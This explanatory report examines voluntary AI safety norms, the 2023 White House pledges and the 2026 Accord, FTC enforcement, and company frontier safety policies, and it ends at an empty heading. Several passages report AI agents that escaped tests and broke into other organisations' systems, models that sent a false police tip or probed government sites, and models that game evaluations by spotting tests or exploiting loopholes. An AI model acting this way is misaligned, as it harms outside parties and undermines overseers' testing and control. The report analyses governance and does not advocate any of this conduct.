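# Voluntary safety norms among AI developers: can outside bodies strengthen them without freezing them?

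## How safety norms form, and how outside bodies can strengthen or freeze them

A voluntary safety norm is a practice that AI developers expect of one another and that no law requires. The clearest example is pre-deployment testing. Before a company releases a model, its staff check whether the model has dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and whether it behaves in ways they did not intend. The practice spread from 2023 among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies also began to publish frontier safety policies, which set out the capabilities that call for particular safeguards, and to let outsiders examine some of their work. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such efforts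 remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into legal duties, a step known as codification.

Voluntary safety norms can erode or freeze. A norm erodes when competition weakens it because nothing outside the company enforces it. It freezes when a government writes it into law and keeps requiring it after there is good reason to think that another requirement would reduce risk more. Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely. A company that is free to change its tests quickly can improve them or abandon them, and a law that stops it from abandoning them may also stop it from improving them.

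### How a practice becomes a norm

*Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people follow a norm provided they believe that others will follow it, and that others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they do not. A developer that tests its models only because its engineers find the results useful has a habit, even if other companies share it, and will stop when the results stop being useful. Under a norm, the developer has a further reason to continue, because it expects its rivals to test and expects trouble from governments, customers or its own staff if they learn that it skipped testing.

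Safety norms among AI developers have formed in a loose sequence: one company publishes a practice, rivals copy it, and governments collect signatures. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies within about a year, and several other developers followed around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish such policies. But the White House had already gathered its first pledges in July 2023, before most of the policies existed.

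After that, those who depart from the norm have to explain why, and their explanations are good evidence that it exists. In *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a study of norms among states, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point to the American government's explanations of why it had to keep using land mines in Korea. It would have had nothing to justify without an emerging norm against mines. Google also had to explain itself in 2025, after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, a spokesperson said the model had undergone pre-release testing. A short card appeared weeks later. That summer, British lawmakers wrote to the head of Google DeepMind in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). They compared the company's conduct with its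 Seoul promises to test models before deployment and to disclose whether governments took part. Google told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling those promises. Both times, the company defended itself by the norm's own standard. But because the promises were voluntary, the letter could do little more than embarrass Google.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, when advocates persuade a first group; a cascade, when others imitate that group; and internalisation, when people stop arguing about it. A tipping point separates emergence from the cascade, and many norms never reach it. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Pre-deployment testing has passed the emergence stage, but developers and governments still disagree about what counts as an adequate test, so it is some way from internalisation.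 A single hold-out also matters more among frontier developers than among nearly two hundred states, because each developer is a sizeable part of the field.

Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a common path from company policy to joint pledge to industry best practice, which legislators may then codify, and gives aviation as the model. He adds that a common safety practice can acquire some legal force before then, because courts that hear negligence claims often ask what similar companies do and can use the practice as a measure of reasonable care.

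### Why a norm that helps everyone can still collapse

A game with two developers and invented numbers shows the weakness. Each developer decides whether to test its next model before release. If both test, each earns 3. If both skip testing, each earns 1, because both have released unreliable products. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while the other earns 0.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
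|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 3 each | Developer 0, rival 4 |
| **Developer skips** | Developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

If its rival tests, a developer earns 4 by skipping tests and 3 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping earns 1 more in either case, so two self-interested developers both skip and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford applies the same model to AI safety commitments.

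Suppose an outside body looks for skipped tests, catches a skipper with probability p and imposes a penalty F. The expected penalty for skipping is then pF. Since skipping gains a developer exactly 1 before any penalty, testing is at least as good a choice when pF is at least 1. With F = 2 and p = 0.25, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so skipping against a rival that tests still earns 3.5 on average, against 3 for testing. Raising either p to 0.5 or F to 4 brings the expected penalty to 1. Skipping then earns 3, the same as testing, and any further rise in p or F makes testing the better choice. Even a huge fine has no effect if nobody can detect a breach, because the expected penalty is then zero.

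Unlike a fine, reputational damage often hurts only the company that stands out. Suppose a developer loses 2 in goodwill if it alone skips testing, but nobody blames either developer when both skip. If its rival tests, a developer now earns 2 by skipping and 3 by testing. If its rival skips, it still earns 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. Both testing and both skipping are now stable outcomes, and which one prevails depends on what each developer believes the other will do. This version is closer to Bicchieri's description, and it explains how a norm can look solid for years and then collapse quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. Some developers have written this dependence on rivals into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,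 Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and found several that measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall together.

The game leaves out a lot. Developers release models repeatedly, so they can respond to a rival's lapse in the next round, and a model that fails in public may leave its maker worse off than testing would have. Nobody knows the real payoffs. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies may face a trade-off between speed and safety, and they report limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work over the long term.

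### What companies, evaluators and governments each add

Self-governance, in which a company or an industry writes, applies and changes its own rules, has the advantages of knowledge and speed. The people who build a model are usually the first to see what it can do. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the expertise to evaluate frontier systems is concentrated in the laboratories that build them, so the gap between those laboratories and everyone else widens each year. A company can also rewrite a test in the week that the test fails, whereas major legislation typically takes years. But a company cannot easily give others a reason to believe its results. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give further reasons not to rely on self-governance: market incentives push developers to underinvest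 in safety, part of the cost of a failure falls on other people and may exceed what the developer could pay, and democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may change society deeply.

Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. They supply credible information, which raises p in the game. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that when outsiders can verify developers' safety claims, less cautious companies have a reason to invest more in safety. The value of these checks depends on access and independence. Barkett and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees authorised to act for the American aviation regulator had done much of the certification work that the regulator nominally oversaw. For AI, they recommend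 evaluators that the developer does not fund and whose access does not depend on its cooperation. Even a fully independent evaluator has limited power, because a company can still release a model after the evaluator reports that it skipped a test.

Regulation supplies the consequences, F in the game, and it reaches companies that never signed a pledge. But regulators usually know less than the companies do, and a company may satisfy them only on paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) uses the term "symbolic compliance" for cases where a company sets up the committees, documents and reviews that a rule requires, but its practices and risks change little.

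### How a requirement freezes

Penalties can keep companies testing without ensuring that the test is any good. In another invented case, a law requires one named test. In the first year, the test catches 60 of every 100 dangerous failures in new models. By the second year, the models have changed and it catches only 20, while researchers have built a different test that would catch 70. Every company complies and passes every inspection, yet 80 of every 100 failures go undetected, when the new test would miss only 30. This is a case of freezing because a better test exists; without one, the law would merely be weak. The law allows companies to run the new test as well, but a company racing its competitors has little reason to pay for both.

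Such a fall is easy to imagine. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Standard tests also lose their value once many models score near the top.

The simplest way to freeze a norm is to write it into a fixed text. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive mandates for a young technology can lock early assumptions into law, and once a statute names a test, only the legislature can remove it. Wildeford gives the example of the American National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment.

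A fixed measure can become outdated even when the rule containing it is well worded. Several regimes have used a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set it at 10<sup>26</sup>. Schuett and colleagues accept such a threshold only as a first filter, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Training compute has since become a weaker proxy, because developers now improve models partly by letting them use more computing power when they answer, which the threshold doesn't count. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern about any threshold based on a model's characteristics, because the frontier keeps moving past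 it.

Incumbents who gain from a rule can also keep it in place. A large developer that has already paid for a required test, and for the staff and paperwork it involves, may prefer that test to a cheaper one that would help newcomers. *Position* (2026) reports critics' argument that rigid regulation raises barriers to entry and strengthens established companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators who try to preserve old bottlenecks in AI development could concentrate the industry and invite capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler regarded capture as a predictable result of regulation. For frontier AI, this is still a prediction based on theory and other industries, because the first laws are too recent to have shown much either way.

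### Telling erosion from honest revision

Safety norms can erode without anyone choosing to be unsafe. Barkett and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had documented damage to the seals on the shuttle's boosters for years, but each safe flight counted as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Eventually, the people who urged delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Barkett and colleagues trace it to four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from those who could act on them, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. An AI developer might likewise shorten its testing once to meet a launch date, see no harm result, and shorten it again. The argument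 is conceptual and rests on three famous disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that these cases can show how such drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

A developer may also be right to shorten its testing if the old test had become useless. Four criteria help to distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones. The first is whether the company said exactly what it changed and why. The second is the evidence for its reasons. The third, and most important, is the effect on risk, since a commitment that sounds weaker may protect people better than the one it replaced. The fourth is who decides, and in particular whether anyone without a stake in the launch date had a say.

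Suppose a company drops a month of manual testing. If it publishes results showing that a week of automated testing finds the same failures, and an outside evaluator confirms them before the change takes effect, it has revised its norm honestly. If it drops the testing because a rival released a model without it, the norm has eroded even if the company publicly admits this, though the admission helps outsiders judge the change.

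Outsiders often lack the information to judge changes to safety policies. Stelling and colleagues observe that without change logs and stated reasons, they cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety policies at seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less prominent. Developers explained eight of the revisions, but on a strict reading their explanations failed to identify 64% of the material changes. On a lenient reading, which accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment affected, they missed 30%. The explanations left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an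 example. A later version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

These figures need some care because language models did much of the coding, no human besides Zhu coded independently, and coders disagreed a good deal about what counts as announcing a change. A weaker commitment also does not necessarily mean a higher risk. The study is therefore relevant mainly to the criterion of stated reasons. It usefully distinguishes a justification, which explains why a policy changed, from a list of what changed, which readers also need.

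### Principles or rules, early or late

A government that wants to keep norms from eroding without freezing them has to decide how precisely to word its requirements. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a specific rule that developers must evaluate their models by a set protocol. A rule gives companies certainty and is easier to enforce, but it can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. A principle still applies when tests change, but it is harder to enforce because the regulator must show that the company's own choice of test fell short. In the game, vague wording lowers p, while specific wording raises p for a test that may no longer be worth enforcing.

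Schuett and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum and recommend starting near the principles. Governments would first require developers to follow high-level principles, with rules only where a requirement is already clear enough. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how companies comply, governments would urgently build up regulators' expertise, and the regime would probably become more rule-based over time. The advice rests on seven assumptions:

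- The risks are poorly understood and change fast.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can nonetheless assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

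Anyone who rejects some of these has reason to want more rules sooner. The plan also depends heavily on the regulator, because under a broad principle somebody has to judge whether a company's tests are good enough. A regulator without enough expertise may accept the company's word. If it never gains that expertise, companies will in effect still govern themselves, despite the law.

Timing poses another problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. As Barkett and colleagues put it, technologies are easiest to control before people understand their effects, but those effects stay unclear until the technology is in wide use. Rule-makers who act early may require the wrong test because they know too little. If they wait, they lose leverage because companies have built their products and customers depend on them. Bengio and colleagues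 describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. California's legislature and governor disagreed over much the same question in 2024, when the governor vetoed the safety bill SB 1047.

In older industries, safety laws often followed an accident. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. Wildeford doubts that this approach will work for AI, since the first great failure could be too large to learn from, and since aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into law. A government can act on less knowledge when a rule is easy to correct. If a regulator can replace a required test within months, an early mistake lasts only months. But the regulator could weaken the test just as quickly under pressure from industry, so someone outside the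 industry needs to watch the changes.

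## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

A pledge is easier to correct than other kinds of rules because its signatories can revise it without waiting for a legislature, but it is also easy to ignore. The American government has gathered two prominent sets of safety pledges from AI companies, one under President Biden in 2023 and one under President Trump in 2026. Researchers have since checked how much evidence there is that the companies kept the 2023 pledges.

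### Eight commitments and no monitor

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple signed alone in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments, which Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, group under product safety, system security and public trust. The companies promised to:

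- test their models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm;
- share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other means of showing that AI produced a sound or an image;
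- publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits and safety;
- carry out research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- put AI to work on large social problems, such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have released its strongest model without the pledge applying to it. Two months later, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. This correction took far less time than amending a statute would have.

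The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The pledges stayed in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The White House had set up no mechanism to monitor them and no penalty for breaking them, so outsiders had to ask the companies about their progress. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä wrote to the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting.

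### What the sixteen companies disclosed

Wang and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in 2025. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise, for 480 scores in all. The researchers gathered documents dated up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately, and then the whole team settled the disagreements.

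The average score was 53.3% (54% in the published version's abstract). OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups were scored more than fifteen months after signing. They suggest that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better.

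Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, separates high scorers from low scorers more clearly than the date of signature does. The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. All six had signed in July 2023. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. This pattern fits a norm that had formed among the largest developers and had not spread far beyond them, although these companies also had more money and staff for publishing documents.

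Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. The published version gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators, and Google and Amazon can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points, or about 17%. Some of the zeros mean little because several signatories hardly develop models and so had few weights to protect.

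Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. The companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking and related methods, but many of them got the points because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do averaged 83.9%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

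These scores measure what companies disclosed, and their conduct may have been better or worse than the scores suggest. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document, so a company could have scored zero and still kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Security staff have good reasons to say little about how they guard model weights, so the 17% is weak evidence of poor security. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

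A point can also overstate what a company has done. Meta earned one on child protection for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A published account of red-teaming doesn't show how hard the testers tried. The study also has no comparable scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed what any company did. It does show that, seventeen months after the first signing, a careful outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

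### The Accord of September 2026

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. The signing followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

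The text fills one page and describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, tracking their capabilities and their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the risk that a model hacks into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and has to ensure that the company acts on them.

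Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the open internet. The monitoring software should raise an alarm, and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed. The external auditor would ask whether the alarm would also sound in other cases. If managers wanted to release the model before anyone repaired the barrier, the board committee would hear of it from people outside the product team. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do next, so the committee could still approve the release.

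Trump called the Accord "morally binding". As the National Law Review points out, it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require audit results to be published. A company may choose and pay its own auditor, which Barkett and colleagues advise against. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

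The lack of a common standard may matter more than the choice of auditor. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with modest controls could therefore pass its audit every year as long as they worked as designed. The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text prescribes no single testing method and no common auditor appointed by the government.

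Officials and signatories filled in some of the detail on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they will find it harder to judge the audit, because each company's standards are internal and its own directors review compliance.

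The promise on hacking soon came into question. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to access government websites and that one had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. Some of this behaviour may predate the signing. Even if none did, people could disagree about whether Anthropic had broken its word. The controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways, which these models apparently tried to do. But the company could answer that it had promised controls, that controls sometimes fail, and that someone had caught the incidents. The Accord gives nobody the authority to decide whether the promise was broken.

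### Can consumer law enforce a pledge?

A public promise may carry legal risk even when the document containing it has no penalty clause. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 and has long applied it to promises that no law required, such as those in companies' privacy policies. Under the test the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

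If a developer advertised its chatbot as independently audited under the Accord but had never hired an auditor, FTC staff could demand its contracts and audit reports, find none, and recommend a complaint. The claim would be specific and false, and some customers, particularly businesses, would plausibly care about it. A case against a developer that had promised "robust" controls and built feeble ones would be much weaker, because the FTC would first have to establish what reasonable customers took "robust" to mean. The developer might also argue that it made the promise to the White House and that no customer relied on it. The Accord's wording would not help that defence, because its signatories state that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

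Even a successful case would usually cost the company little at first. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It normally obtains an order forbidding the company to repeat the conduct, often for twenty years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers directly in court. Heavy fines become possible once a company breaks an order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. In the game with two developers, the penalty F is therefore close to zero for the first breach, apart from legal costs and embarrassment, and may be very large for the second.

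Such an order would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty for one company. That could stop the company from backing out, but it could also freeze the promise if the order named a particular test and the FTC was slow to change it.

Deception law also applies only when a company's actions don't match its claims. A developer can comply by improving its safety work or by promising less, and promising less is easier. A company that never made the promise can't be held to it under this part of the law. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies joined six governments in the "Paris call", a pledge to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The FTC might try to hold Anthropic or OpenAI to the pledge, but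 it could not do the same with Google or Meta.

The FTC began an inquiry in the summer of 2026, before the Accord, and confirmed it at the end of September. On 14 October, it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* adds that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency reportedly also plans to question senior executives and send demands to other organisations. A demand for documents is an early step and is not an accusation of breaking the law.

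The White House pledges are not among the reported subjects of the inquiry, although the marketing materials may repeat them. Much of the inquiry seems to concern whether the companies took reasonable precautions. That question fits better under the ban on unfair practices, which applies regardless of what a company has promised but requires proof of substantial injury to consumers. It is unclear how well that ban would fit a case in which a model attacks another business during testing.

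Politics will also affect how far the FTC goes. Engadget notes that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, members of which met the signatories in December to plan the Accord's implementation. He may therefore know the commitments well, but an agency might hesitate to declare that a voluntary scheme has failed when its own head has a part in it. State attorneys general can act independently of him. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, and many such state laws allow fines for a first violation.

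### Did the second pledge learn from the first?

Drawing on the 2023 pledge, Wang and colleagues recommended that governments word commitments precisely, fit them to each company's role, and make sure the public can verify them. There is no sign that the Accord's drafters used the study, but its recommendations are a fair test of the Accord.

The Accord is more precise than the 2023 pledges. The 2023 signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which could mean almost anything, while the Accord calls for an independent board committee, which a company either has or does not. The dates that followed in December are more precise still. The Accord also adds a check on the company's controls, whereas the 2023 text had outsiders mainly test models. This is an improvement because a good result for one model reveals little about how the company will handle the next. The government's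 own testing of models before release falls under a separate order of June 2026.

The Accord also fits its signatories somewhat better, since there are six instead of sixteen and most are frontier developers. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI.

The Accord is weaker than the 2023 pledges on public verification. In 2023 the companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and safety evaluations, and researchers could score them on how well they kept that promise. The Accord has no equivalent. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company's directors will learn of it, but the public may never know. A study like that of Wang and colleagues could establish in 2027 whether each company had an auditor, but probably not what the auditor had found.

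The argument for Schuett and colleagues' broad principles might also apply to loose wording, and the National Law Review makes a similar case for requirements like the Accord's. The 2023 pledge partly supports this argument. It required red-teaming without naming a method, so companies could replace their tests as models changed and still comply.

But much of the vagueness in both pledges has nothing to do with methods. The pledges could require that auditors have no financial tie to the company, and set a deadline for publishing a summary of the audit, without committing anyone to a particular test. Leaving out such rules makes a breach harder to prove without giving safety researchers any more freedom. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team scored the same companies separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 items, partly because the commitments were so ambiguous. If careful readers disagree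 on about a quarter of the items, a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken its promise.

Rules about proof can become outdated as well. An audit may turn into a checklist that companies learn to pass, and a law that allowed only a few approved firms to do audits could keep out better evaluators. Still, a government could correct those mistakes without guessing which safety test will work best in five years, so it has less reason to wait before setting such rules.

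The signatories accept in the Accord that it may eventually make sense to write the four layers into law. Congress may take up the subject after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

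## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

The White House pledges committed companies to testing, but each company still had to decide which results would be concerning and how to respond. Frontier developers record those decisions in their safety policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own policy, judges whether its models have met the conditions in it, and can change it.

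### How a policy works

Most policies follow an if-then pattern. The company names a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, known as a capability threshold, and its staff run evaluations to check whether a model has reached it. If the model has, the company must add safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Under a strict policy, the company must hold back the release or stop training if it can't add them in time.

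METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, quotes OpenAI's rules for two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

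A poor evaluation can miss a capability the model has. A model that fails when asked once may succeed if it can reason step by step or make several attempts, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of policy changes that some of its early evaluations lacked these basic techniques, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

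### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic has already had to act on its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets this threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

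When Anthropic trains a new model, its staff test how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, they ran trials with novices, checked whether the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions. Anthropic's policy doesn't require specific tests or set a pass mark. The company dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This reduces the risk of freezing the tests while better ones are developed, but it also gives outsiders less to check.

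Test results may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. In doubtful cases the company has assumed that the model is over the threshold, and in May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

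These safeguards include classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic's staff and outsiders who earn bounties search for jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. Security controls make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic then asks whether these measures support a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model has made individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

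The company explains its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the classifiers, and engineers can't fix it for months. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks below acceptable levels. By that standard, the company should have withdrawn the model until it had a fix. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its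 models safer, but no clause requires a pause in this case. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not keep its unconditional promises.

### From one policy to twelve

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own, and four more joined them later. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published a policy by March 2025. Two others, IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents. Stelling and colleagues list the remaining six, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, as not having published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba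 did not sign the commitments or publish a policy.

METR picked out nine elements from the first three policies and counted how many of the twelve contained each.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
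| Drawing out full capabilities in tests | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

All twelve companies explained how they might change their policies, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. The counts rose slightly during 2025, but they don't establish that the norm is spreading, because METR recorded only whether an element was present, and a company can weaken an element without removing it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version removed in August. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. In December, METR still counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds.

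### How strong are the promises?

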